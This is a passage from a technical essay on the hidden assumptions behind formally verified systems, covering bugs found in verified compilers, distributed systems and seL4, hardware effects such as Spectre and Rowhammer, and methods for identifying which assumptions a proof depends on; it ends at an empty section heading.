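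The survey's percentages are less reliable than its recommendations. Li and colleagues coded the assumptions by hand, and they acknowledge that they may have used the label for simplifications as a catch-all, including for assumptions about sensing or neural networks. They chose papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favours modelling. They also left out research on human interaction, scheduling and security, which partly explains why they found few assumptions about humans. Because the survey covers published papers rather than deployed systems, an assumption missing from a paper may have been cut for length but documented by the company that built the system.

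### Where verified systems have failed

We need to study failures of verified systems to learn which assumptions turn out to be false, since a survey of papers can't show this. If the proof is correct, any violation of the guarantee must come from a false assumption, so the aim is to identify which assumptions failed.

The early evidence comes from compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. Anyone who proves something about source code and then runs the compiled program relies on the compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Csmith avoids constructs to which the C standard gives no single meaning, so when two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong,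 and a majority vote usually shows which.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found over three years in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of its translation correct. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it generate wrong code, all in its unverified front end, which processes the source text. In one case the compiled program evaluated −1 ≤ 1 as false. Two more bugs produced numbers too large for a 16-bit instruction field. CompCert's model of the processor left out that limit because its developers assumed, correctly in these cases, that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would catch such numbers.

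CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no case where the version under development generated wrong code, though it had found such cases in every other compiler in the study. But Csmith's test programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result does not cover those parts of the language.

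Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, asked the same question about programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and by testing it with simulated network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs:

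- 11 involved the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system;
- 2 were in specifications;
- 3 were in the tools around the verifier.

Chapar's algorithm needs a network that delivers every message once, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicate of an old update could therefore overwrite newer data. The developers could have discharged the delivery assumption themselves by adding acknowledgements and discarding duplicates, although it looks like a domain hypothesis about networks.

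In Verdi, a function generated from verified code ran out of memory and crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover memory use, so the implicit assumption was that memory would never run out.

The worst tool bug made IronFleet's build program report success whenever the underlying prover crashed, even for a program that asserted a falsehood. One of the specification bugs is disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server would execute duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The developers replied that their specification had never ruled out executing duplic 
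ate requests.

Over more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols the servers use to reach agreement, which were the main subject of the proofs. In a sample of 555 bug reports from four unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocol. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list message about the paper, objects that the useful comparison is with systems that other techniques have checked at the same cost, a comparison that neither study includes.

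Both studies suggest looking first at the interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools, where Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs. These usually run to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of what the proofs rely on. A testing kit aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from their search, so their study is no evidence that those are sound.

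Neither study measures how often verified systems fail in use. Yang and colleagues generated programs unlike those people write, and Fonseca and colleagues provoked many of the faults on purpose. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many systems were running, for how long and under what load, which neither study includes.

### The same pattern in 2026

Newer work examines verified cryptography. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. *The Verification Facade* (2026), a later count by his firm, Symbolic Software, reaches 16 across six projects and includes wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms.

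The developer, Cryspen (called CE Labs in Kobeissi's paper), sees it differently. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* lists the compilers, tools and libraries that users must trust, and states that parts of libcrux are still unverified. The company also wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code, a claim that Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) quotes and contests. Whether the claim holds depends partly on whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code, but the distinction matters little to users because they are exposed either way.

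A second case concerns Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs for a computer to check. An AI system translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the translated version correct. According to the main theorem, shown in a presentation by Lean (2026), decompressing compressed data returns the original, on the one written condition that the data does not exceed a chosen maximum size. The theorem does not mention the runtime, the C++ code that manages memory while a Lean program runs.

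*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how a programmer tested a verified zlib with random inputs in April 2026. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million executions, but the programmer found a buffer overflow in the runtime and a denial-of-service bug in a part of the program that had no specification.

A proof also relies on its checker being correct. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) uses the standard term *trusted computing base* for everything a proof relies on but does not cover, and calls it "the main threat to validity". In the study by Fonseca and colleagues, the serious tool bugs were all outside the verifier's core, but it is no longer safe to generalize from that finding. In July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall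 (2026), Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, and an independent checker both accepted it. Three days later, a user traced the result to a kernel bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting another invalid proof because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

When a team checks its own proofs, the soundness of the checker is a domain hypothesis, and running a second checker is a reasonable test of it. The same assumption becomes an expectation about attackers if the team accepts proofs from strangers, because an attacker can search for a false proof that both checkers accept.

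## The assumption that hardware works as modelled

Even when the proof checker is sound, a proof about software relies on the processor behaving as the model describes. The seL4 kernel is an unusually well-documented case because its developers publish their assumptions about the hardware and report the defects they find in it.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, so device drivers, file systems and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. The paper *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code are *functionally correct*, meaning that they never do anything the kernel's specification rules out.

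The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, an executable specification and the C code. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. For example, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run. The executable specification describes how the kernel does it, in this case by going through the programs in order of priority. Klein and colleagues defined a relation R between the states of a lower description and those of the one above it. They proved that if R links a lower state to an upper state, then for every step the lower description takes, the upper description has a step that leaves the two new states linked by R. This covers runs of any length, so the abstract specification permits every behaviour of the C code.

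In all three descriptions, an application may at any time change anything it has access to. The theorem therefore does not assume that applications are well written or honest.

Later proofs added two security properties: *integrity*, which means that an application cannot change data without authorization, and *confidentiality*, which means that it cannot learn data without authorization. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains many of the proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only functional correctness for 64-bit Intel processors. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that the verification so far covers only a single processor core.

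### The published assumptions

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware were all correct. The current list, in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, is longer and more exact:

| Subject | What users have to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | the executable does what the C code means | removed on some platforms |
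| Assembly code | about 340 lines on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel | assumed |
| Boot code | about 1,200 lines that set up the kernel's initial state | assumed |
| Cache and address-translation management | the kernel uses these functions correctly, and they do not affect its behaviour | assumed |
| The kernel's own view of memory | the developers found all the conditions under which it is consistent | partly proved, partly argued by hand |
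| Devices that access memory directly | there are none, or they do not overwrite the kernel | assumed |
| Hardware | it works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions | assumed |
| Side channels | the model includes every way in which information can flow | known to be false |

The developers removed the compiler from the list of assumptions by finding a way to check its output. After each compilation, a set of automatic tools proves that the machine code means the same as the C code in the main proof. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the correctness of the GCC compiler, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, since a wrong translation would fail the check. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, this works on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the RISC-V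 result as the first for any 64-bit architecture. The check still assumes that a formal description of the processor's instructions is accurate and that its tools are sound, though the seL4 Foundation concedes that these tools give less assurance than the prover used for the rest.

The last row of the table is unusual because the developers themselves say the assumption is false. Their proof, like the ARM proof by Khakpour and colleagues, uses a model without a clock, so the confidentiality theorem is valid but does not cover timing leaks.

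The entry on devices leaves some proofs to whoever builds a product on seL4. Many network cards and disk controllers write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs its own proof. Some hardware can confine these devices, but *Verified Configurations* lists no configuration whose proof covers that hardware.

### State missing from the model

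The leak that Anna Lyons found soon after the information-flow proof came from the processor's *exclusive monitor*. Programs that share data sometimes need to read a value, change it and write it back without interference. On Arm processors, a special load instruction marks the address, and a matching store succeeds only if the mark is still there. The exclusive monitor stores the mark between the two instructions. On ARMv6 processors, seL4 did not clear the monitor when it switched between programs, so one program could send a signal to another that was supposed to be isolated from it.

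The false assumption was that the model contained all the state that programs could share. Murray and van Oorschot explain that the model left out the monitor because the kernel never used it. As a result, confidentiality failed, but functional correctness still held because the kernel did everything its specification required.

Lyons's discovery led the team to look for similar gaps. They took Anthony Fox and Magnus Myreen's model of the whole ARM instruction set, which its developers had tested extensively against real processors, and proved a confidentiality property about it. Their main aim was to find other state that the kernel should clear. Arm also changed the hardware. ARMv8 processors clear the monitor automatically on the instruction that returns from the kernel to a program, as a user notes in *does load store exclusive violate hypervisor transparency*, a post on Arm's forum.

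Even a well-tested instruction-set model has gaps where the manufacturer has specified nothing. Arm's manual calls the effect of some instructions "UNPREDICTABLE" and some results "UNKNOWN", which leaves chip designers free to do what is convenient. The model treats unpredictable effects as errors and represents every unknown value by the same fixed constant. One could therefore prove in the model that a certain instruction always returns the same unknown value, which is probably false of every real chip. Whether such a mismatch matters depends on the property being proved. Murray and van Oorschot think it does little harm to proofs of isolation, because the manual forbids unknown values from revealing anything a program could not already learn.

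It is safer to model hardware as able to do anything that its manual does not exclude. Klein and colleagues specified hardware operations this way, allowing each one to change its own part of the machine's state arbitrarily. A proof based on such a specification holds for any chip whose operations each change only their own part of the state.

### Two defects from 2026

In July 2026, the developers fixed two defects that affected verified configurations. Both were in areas on the published list.

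The first defect could crash the kernel on ARMv7. Applications can ask the kernel to maintain the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), the kernel did not check whether the memory was still mapped, meaning that it still had a valid address. If it was not, the operation caused a fault inside the kernel and crashed the whole system. Klein and colleagues had assumed that cache operations do not affect the C program's memory, and had warned that this is true only if the kernel uses them correctly. The kernel did not use them correctly in this case, and the defect was in every earlier version. The guarantee that the kernel never crashes was therefore false for any system that gave an untrusted program permission to request these operations. Systems built with the two standard toolkits do not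 give untrusted programs this permission.

The second defect resembles the monitor leak. When seL4 switched between certain privileged programs, such as guest operating systems, it could overwrite one program's register value with another's. This time integrity failed, but only for that register. The model's confidentiality and integrity theorems remained valid because they assume that registers are saved and restored correctly.

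The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009. The crash does not contradict this, because the proof did not cover the faulty operation. The same page reports small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover, and *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

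Caches can also break integrity in a way that a model without them cannot represent. On some processors, an application can give one memory location two addresses, one cached and one uncached, and reading them can then return different values. A security check may approve one value while the system later uses the other. Researchers demonstrated this on ARM processors, and it affected a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine) whose security proof used a model without caches.

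### Effects below the instruction set

An instruction set describes what each instruction does to registers and memory but not how long it takes, so that manufacturers can build faster chips without changing what programs compute. Modern processors use this freedom to predict which way a branch will go and start on the instructions there. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the cache may still hold data that those instructions fetched. Another program can sometimes infer from timing which data they fetched. This is the basis of Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018.

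Murray and van Oorschot illustrate the problem with two lines of code that read an array element only after checking that the index is within bounds. In a model without branch prediction, one can prove that the code affects only the parts of the cache that hold its own variables. This is false on many real processors, where a wrong guess about the result of the bounds check makes the processor fetch data from beyond the end of the array.

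Secrecy failed because discarded instructions can leave observable traces, contrary to what was assumed. Functional correctness and integrity still held, because the processor restores registers and memory to their correct values. Even seL4's confidentiality theorem still held in a narrow sense, since it had never covered timing. But a user who bought an isolated system to protect an encryption key would have got less protection than expected.

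Later research has also found flaws in the repairs. Intel added hardware to its processors to keep predictions made for ordinary programs separate from those made for the kernel. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025) showed that the predictor updates its records with a delay, so a prediction can be stored under the wrong privilege level, which again made it possible to leak protected memory. Intel's correction slowed one processor generation by up to 2.7% in their measurements.

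### Memory and processors that make errors

Rowhammer is a physical effect that can flip bits without writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, and frequent access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows. This disturbance became a problem as manufacturers packed the cells more closely.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor. Neural networks usually run on such processors, often on machines that several customers share. Flipping a single bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. One bit can do this because a 16-bit floating-point number has five exponent bits, and changing the highest from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight that large can overwhelm the rest of the network's computation.

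A proof about a neural network applies to one particular set of weights, so after a bit flip changes one, the proof describes a network that is no longer running. A kernel loses just as much, since its functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality all rely on memory keeping its contents. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if hardware is faulty or somebody can make it misbehave.

Processors can also compute wrong results without any attacker. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google found a few unreliable cores per several thousand machines. Such a core may pass ordinary tests and fail only on certain instructions or data. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor at Facebook that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Software that used the calculation to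 work out file sizes treated some files as empty, and data went missing without an error message. In its account of training the Llama 3 language model, Meta attributes 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption.

The assumption here was that a processor either executes its instructions correctly or reports a fault. If a core does neither, every guarantee about the software running on it is no longer justified. Guarantees on other machines are unaffected, which makes this kind of failure easier to handle than Rowhammer. Operators can also estimate how often cores fail and plan for it, whereas a Rowhammer attacker chooses which machine to attack and when.

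### Proofs over real numbers

Neural-network verification has a similar gap that arises even on perfect hardware. A typical result is that no sufficiently small change to an image alters the network's classification. Many verifiers prove this for a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits and therefore need rounding. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷, while 10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷ + 1 gives 1.

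Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error can invalidate robustness claims. They took trained image classifiers and a verifier that is supposed to give an exact answer for every input. They searched for images that the verifier declared robust by a very small margin, and found slightly altered versions that the real network classified differently. They also constructed networks for which a second kind of verifier, which computes safe approximations, gave wrong results.

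One response is to make the verifier account for its own rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that this still leaves out the rounding errors of the deployed network. Such a verifier bounds the exact, real-number output, but the deployed network's rounded output may fall outside those bounds. In the example above, a verifier could correctly prove that the sum is exactly 1 while the deployed program prints 0. Graphics processors make this harder because the order of operations may change from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this.

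The theorem about the real-valued network still holds in all these cases, but the guarantee about the deployed one fails. How much this matters depends on who supplied the network. Rounding errors are usually tiny in an honestly trained network, so a margin helps. If the correct class wins by at least m in exact arithmetic and rounding can change the difference by at most e, the classification is safe whenever m > e. But e must cover every order of operations that the hardware might use, and Szász and colleagues argue that finding tight bounds of this kind is much harder than ordinary verification. An untrusted supplier may have designed the network to make e large, so a buyer cannot assume that e is small.

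### Repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to add the missing part to the model. In 2009, Klein and colleagues left the description of the cache and the address-translation hardware blank so that somebody could fill it in later with few changes to the rest. For the hypervisor with the cache problem, researchers proved that certain countermeasures restore integrity, and reduced the extra work to conditions that existing tools can check on a model without caches. Such proofs can take a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years, and Heiser reports that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Proofs also uncover defects, including, according to the release notes, a number of the problems in the kernel's real-time configuration that were fixed in July 2026.

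For timing leaks, the model needs facts that manufacturers do not publish. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2021), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, propose that a processor should come with a statement of what it may leak. Their contract assigns to each program p and starting state s a record C(p, s) of everything an attacker is allowed to learn, such as which addresses the program reads. Write H(p, s) for what an attacker can actually observe on the hardware. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states s and s′:

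C(p, s) = C(p, s′) implies H(p, s) = H(p, s′)

Suppose s and s′ differ only in a secret key. The programmer has to show that the permitted record is the same for both. The processor's contract then ensures that the attacker's observations are also the same, so the attacker learns nothing about the key from them. The hardware's guarantee thus discharges an assumption of the software. A contract that permits more leakage allows faster processors but requires more work from programmers, who may have to protect secrets even on paths that the program never actually takes.

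Checking that a processor satisfies its contract is easier when the design is public. *Specification and Verification of Side-channel Security for Open-source Processors via Leakage Contracts* (Wang, Mohr and colleagues, 2023) does this for three open-source RISC-V processors, all much simpler than server chips. For closed designs, *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2022) runs random programs and looks for leaks that the contract does not allow, which can reveal violations but can't prove that the processor satisfies the contract.

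An operating system can also try to remove timing differences itself. *Time Protection* (2018) describes how to do this in seL4, though a complete proof was then out of reach. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports on work towards one. The kernel divides the large caches among programs, clears the small ones at every switch, and waits so that each switch takes the same time. According to Sison (2026), this wastes memory because the large caches can only be divided into a fixed number of equal parts, and data that programs share needs either copying or extra clearing. Many existing processors also keep some state that no instruction can clear. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) therefore gives an open-source processor a new instruction for clearing such state.

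Error-correcting memory protects against memory errors by storing extra bits, from which it can usually repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two. On the graphics card in *GPUHammer*, turning it on prevents the observed errors but slows some neural networks by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory. It is less reliable against an attacker who can flip several bits in the same word, and it doesn't help when a core calculates wrongly. To guard against that, an operator can run a computation on two cores and compare the results, which takes twice the computing, or on three and take a majority vote. Neither method helps against Spectre, because every copy leaks the same secret.

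### Whether the list ever ends

After Spectre, a modeller can add prediction to the model, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that there is no guarantee that another exotic processor feature won't have to be added next year. A proof that lists known effects one by one can always omit one that is not yet known.

Some repairs avoid this by covering a whole class of effects. The new instruction in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* can erase all processor state that the instruction set does not define, including state in components nobody has yet found a way to exploit. A leakage contract limits what the processor reveals through any mechanism. If a design is proven to satisfy its contract, a newly discovered attack on it has to use something outside the design, such as power consumption or the physics of the chip.

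No proof about a memory chip's logical design would have revealed Rowhammer, because Rowhammer does not violate that design. The seL4 Foundation accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and need validation by means other than proof. Statistics from large fleets of machines can help validate assumptions about random faults, but they are of little use for assumptions about attacks.

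Known assumptions, though, are a greater weakness of a verified system than unknown physics. The kernel crash and the overwritten register of July 2026 came from assumptions that the developers had published years before. The Foundation thinks that known methods could in principle verify the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware management as well, and that the remaining difficulty is to combine those methods in one framework. Until somebody does, the next defect is more likely to come from these few thousand lines of code than from an undiscovered effect in the silicon.

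## Finding the assumptions a proof cannot do without

The leak through the exclusive monitor broke seL4's confidentiality but not its functional correctness. Whether an assumption matters therefore depends on the guarantee. A plain list of assumptions does not show which guarantees depend on which assumptions, but software can work out much of this.

### What "load-bearing" means

Let T be the list of assumptions, and write T ⊢ G for "the guarantee G follows from T and the model". An assumption a on the list is *load-bearing* for G if G follows from the whole list but not from the list without a:

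T ⊢ G, but T \ {a} ⊬ G

(RAND, an American research organization, uses the same word for assumptions that a plan depends on.)

For the warehouse robot, let G be the guarantee that the moving cart never hits a person who is standing still. The proof of G needs all four of the original assumptions. Without the speed limit, for example, the cart could be moving at 4 m/s and would need 5 m to stop.

It is easy to confuse this property with two others. A particular proof may use an assumption that a different proof of the same guarantee avoids. And an assumption may be likely or unlikely to fail, whatever the proofs do with it. Some additions to the cart's list show the difference:

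- The designers limit the load to 300 kg and calculate the braking distance from the mass of the cart and the force of its brakes. Their proof uses the limit. But the list already says that the cart slows down at 2 m/s² or more, so a shorter proof works without it.
- The motor's gearing makes speeds above 2 m/s impossible. Every proof from the list still needs the speed limit, although it will almost certainly never fail.
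- The list says that the wireless network is working. This may be false every week, but no proof about braking has to use it, because the cart brakes without the network.

The only logical connection among the three properties is that if every proof needs an assumption, the designers' own proof uses it. The braking assumption has all three, because brakes wear out.

### Deleting assumptions

We can apply the definition by removing each assumption in turn and using software to try to prove the guarantee from all the others. If the software finds a counterexample, meaning a possible run in which the other assumptions are true and the guarantee is false, the proof needs the removed assumption. If the software finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the question stays open.

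A variation is to leave out each assumption found unnecessary before testing the next one. The result is a *minimal* set, which is enough for the proof but would not be if any member were removed. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, prove that one pass through the list is enough. If an assumption was kept, the proof failed without it while the list still included everything in the final set. Removing more assumptions cannot make a failed proof succeed, so the proof would also fail if that assumption were removed from the final set.

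This method can be slow because each test is a new attempt at the whole proof. Ghassabani and colleagues tried it on 476 models with properties their software could prove, and it did not finish within an hour on 19 of them.

### Reading the dependencies off one proof

A faster method uses information that the software already has. To prove G from a list of assumptions, a *solver*, a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all be true together, looks for a case in which every assumption is true and G is false. If there is no such case, the guarantee follows. Many solvers can then also report an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the conditions that is already contradictory. For the cart, the core would contain the four original assumptions and the negation of G, but probably not the wireless network. "Probably", because solvers don't promise a minimal core. (Some proof assistants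 can similarly list the axioms behind a theorem.)

Silva, Martins and Mendes (2026), in *ProofPulse*, apply this to Dafny, a language in which programmers write preconditions and postconditions and software tries to prove them. They compared their tool's output with human judgements on a benchmark of 252 programs written by language models. When the tool used the solver's cores directly, it counted preconditions as required in three cases where people judged them optional. These errors disappeared when the tool shortened each core by deletion, which takes little computation because a core is already small. In six cases the tool still reported preconditions as unused although people considered them required. It always reports conditions containing "for all" as unused, even when the proof needs them, which may explain some of these cases.

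An unnecessary assumption can also be a sign that the guarantee is too weak. In one example from Silva and colleagues, a program calculates the volume of a cylinder and requires that the radius not be negative. The proof doesn't need this requirement, because the square of a negative number is positive. But nobody wants the volume of a cylinder with a negative radius, so the right response is to recheck the postcondition before deleting the precondition.

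### Validity cores for systems that keep running

An unsatisfiable core explains a solver's answer to only one query. A safety proof about a system that runs indefinitely is usually an induction, which takes several queries and often needs extra facts, called *lemmas*, that the software must generate. Some lemmas turn out to be unnecessary, but they may depend on further assumptions, which then seem necessary too.

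An *inductive validity core* is a subset of the model's parts, including any assumptions written into it, from which the safety property still follows. Ghassabani and colleagues compute one from a finished proof in three steps:

1. Find the smallest number of consecutive steps that the induction has to consider at once.
2. Keep only the lemmas needed for the property, then the lemmas needed for those lemmas, and so on.
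3. Ask the solver which parts of the model the remaining argument uses.

One example is a program that combines its input with its previous output by some function f, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The total is never negative whatever f does, because an absolute value cannot be negative, so f is not in the core. An ordinary dependency analysis would keep f because it affects the total, even though the guarantee does not depend on it.

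With the fastest solver, this method added an average of 17% to the proof time. The cores were about 21% larger than minimal ones on average, but the worst was more than eight times as large. One reason is that the method keeps the lemmas of the original proof, while a smaller core may need a proof with different lemmas. The method therefore identifies roughly what this proof needs, and it takes more work to find what every proof needs. Ghassabani and colleagues show that checking whether a core is minimal is as hard as verifying a system.

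### Two sensors, either of which is enough

The designers might fit a second sensor and have the cart brake when either one detects an obstacle. The list would then include the assumptions that the left sensor detects any obstacle 2.0 m ahead and that the right sensor does too. The guarantee still follows if either assumption is deleted and the other is kept. Deleting one assumption at a time therefore identifies neither as necessary, even though the cart will drive into people if both sensors fail.

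The result is correct, since the cart can do without either one of its sensors, but it is incomplete. There are two minimal sets of assumptions, each consisting of speed, reaction time, braking and one of the two sensors. If the software drops each unnecessary assumption as it goes through the list, it finds only one of these sets, and the order of the list determines which. A reader who sees only that set could wrongly conclude that the sensor in it is indispensable or that the other one is useless.

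An assumption is indispensable exactly when it belongs to every minimal set of assumptions that proves the guarantee. If the guarantee follows without the assumption, we can shrink the rest of the list to a minimal set that omits it. Otherwise, every set that proves the guarantee contains it. *Efficient Generation of All Minimal Inductive Validity Cores* (Ghassabani, Whalen and Gacek) calls the parts in every minimal core MUST elements and the parts in only some of them MAY elements. An empty MUST set suggests that the designers have built in fault tolerance.

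The paper's example has the same structure as the two-sensor cart. A switch on an aircraft turns on a device when either of two altimeters shows that the aircraft is below a certain height. The property is that the device is on whenever both altimeters show this. The model has eight parts and therefore 256 subsets, but the algorithm needed to test only six. It always picks a largest subset not yet ruled out. If the property follows from that subset, the algorithm shrinks the subset to a core and rules out everything that contains the core. If the property doesn't follow, the algorithm rules out that subset and all smaller subsets of it.

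A failed test also identifies assumptions that the proof cannot drop together. The property still followed when the algorithm removed either altimeter reading, but not when it removed both, so the proof needs at least one of them. For the cart, the minimal groups of assumptions whose removal breaks the guarantee are the speed limit alone, the reaction time alone, the braking rate alone, and the two sensors together.

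Of the 475 models that Ghassabani and colleagues tested, 394 had only one minimal core. However, which assumptions a proof cannot do without depends on how finely the engineers divide up the model. Suppose they replace "the left sensor detects any obstacle" with "the left sensor works" and "there is enough light", and do the same for the right sensor. The assumption about light is now in every minimal core, so the proof cannot do without it. This was not visible in the coarser list.

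### When the assumptions contradict each other

Vacuous guarantees also make the deletion test unreliable. In the earlier contradictory list, the cart slows down at 2 m/s² or more on a floor that allows only 1 m/s². If we delete the assumptions about the speed limit, the sensor and the reaction time one at a time, the contradiction remains and the proof still succeeds. By this test, the cart needs no speed limit, sensor or prompt reaction, and the braking rate is the only necessary assumption.

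Engineers therefore need to check for vacuity before they trust any of these methods. They can do this directly by using a solver to look for a case in which all the assumptions are true. If none exists, the assumptions are contradictory, and an unsatisfiable core shows which ones conflict.

A *smoke test* does something similar inside a program. The engineer inserts a statement that is always false and runs the verifier to see whether it can prove it. If it can, either the program can never reach that point or the assumptions contradict each other there. Silva and colleagues note that smoke tests produce many warnings. Their tool instead shows which parts of a program a proof used. In one example, a program has a precondition that nothing can satisfy, and Dafny accepts a proof that 2 equals 3. The tool marks the whole body of the program as unused and shows that the proof uses only the precondition.

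A guarantee can be almost as empty when its assumptions are consistent as when they contradict each other. If nothing in the model ever comes within 2.0 m of the cart, then "the cart stops whenever an obstacle comes within 2.0 m" is true, and would be true even if the cart had no brakes. To catch this, engineers can replace part of the property, here "the cart stops", with something else and check whether the proof still works. Ghassabani and colleagues add that a property may pass such a test and still depend on an environment so restricted that the system would not work in its actual surroundings. To show that the assumptions are consistent, a solver only has to find one possible warehouse that satisfies them, and that warehouse need not resemble the one where the cart will run.

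### The weakest assumption

Deletion treats each assumption as something to keep or drop whole, but often a weaker version would be enough. The cart has to slow down, but not necessarily at 2 m/s². With speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, it avoids a standing person 2.0 m ahead exactly when

vt + v²/2a < 2.0

This formula is the weakest assumption about these three quantities. A cart with worn brakes that slows down at only 1.2 m/s² violates the original list, but it satisfies the formula at 1.8 m/s because it stops within 0.45 + 1.35 = 1.8 m.

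Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (2002), show how to compute the assumption a software component needs about its environment. They worked on autonomous software at NASA, where developers usually checked a component against an environment that could do anything, got a false alarm, and guessed at assumptions until the false alarms stopped. Their method determines whether the component is safe in every environment, in none, or in exactly those that satisfy an assumption it computes.

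One of their examples is a program that updates some shared data. It first takes a lock that only one program can hold at a time, and releases the lock afterwards. The environment may also update the data, and the two must never do so at once. The method has three steps:

1. Combine the program, the lock and the requirement into one diagram of states, in which every violation leads to an error state. If no run can reach the error state, the program is safe in every environment.
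2. If the program's own actions could lead from some state to the error state, mark that state as an error too, because the environment has no way to prevent the violation. If this reaches the starting state, the program is unsafe in every environment.
3. Forbid every sequence of environment actions that might lead to an error, and allow all the others.

If the environment starts an update without the lock, the program may start its own update at any moment, so step 2 marks that situation as an error. The resulting assumption is that the environment updates the data only while it holds the lock. Since this is the weakest assumption that works, engineers can reject any environment that violates it without being too strict. Giannakopoulou and colleagues also suggest checking the assumption while the system runs.

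*Towards Explanation-based Distributed Goal Satisfaction* (Reinecke and Schupp, 2026) proposes applying the same idea to systems already in operation. In its example, a wind turbine produces 4.76 units of energy instead of the required 6 to 7 because another turbine upwind takes 30% of its wind. Software searches for a smallest set of changeable assumptions whose removal makes the target possible again, and finds the assumption about the upwind turbine. It then calculates that the target can be met if the upwind turbine takes at most 2/17 of the wind, or about 12%, and sends that turbine this limit. The method needs an exact model of how each shared quantity affects the target, and Reinecke and Schupp have demonstrated it only on a simple chain of components.

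### Learning an assumption automatically

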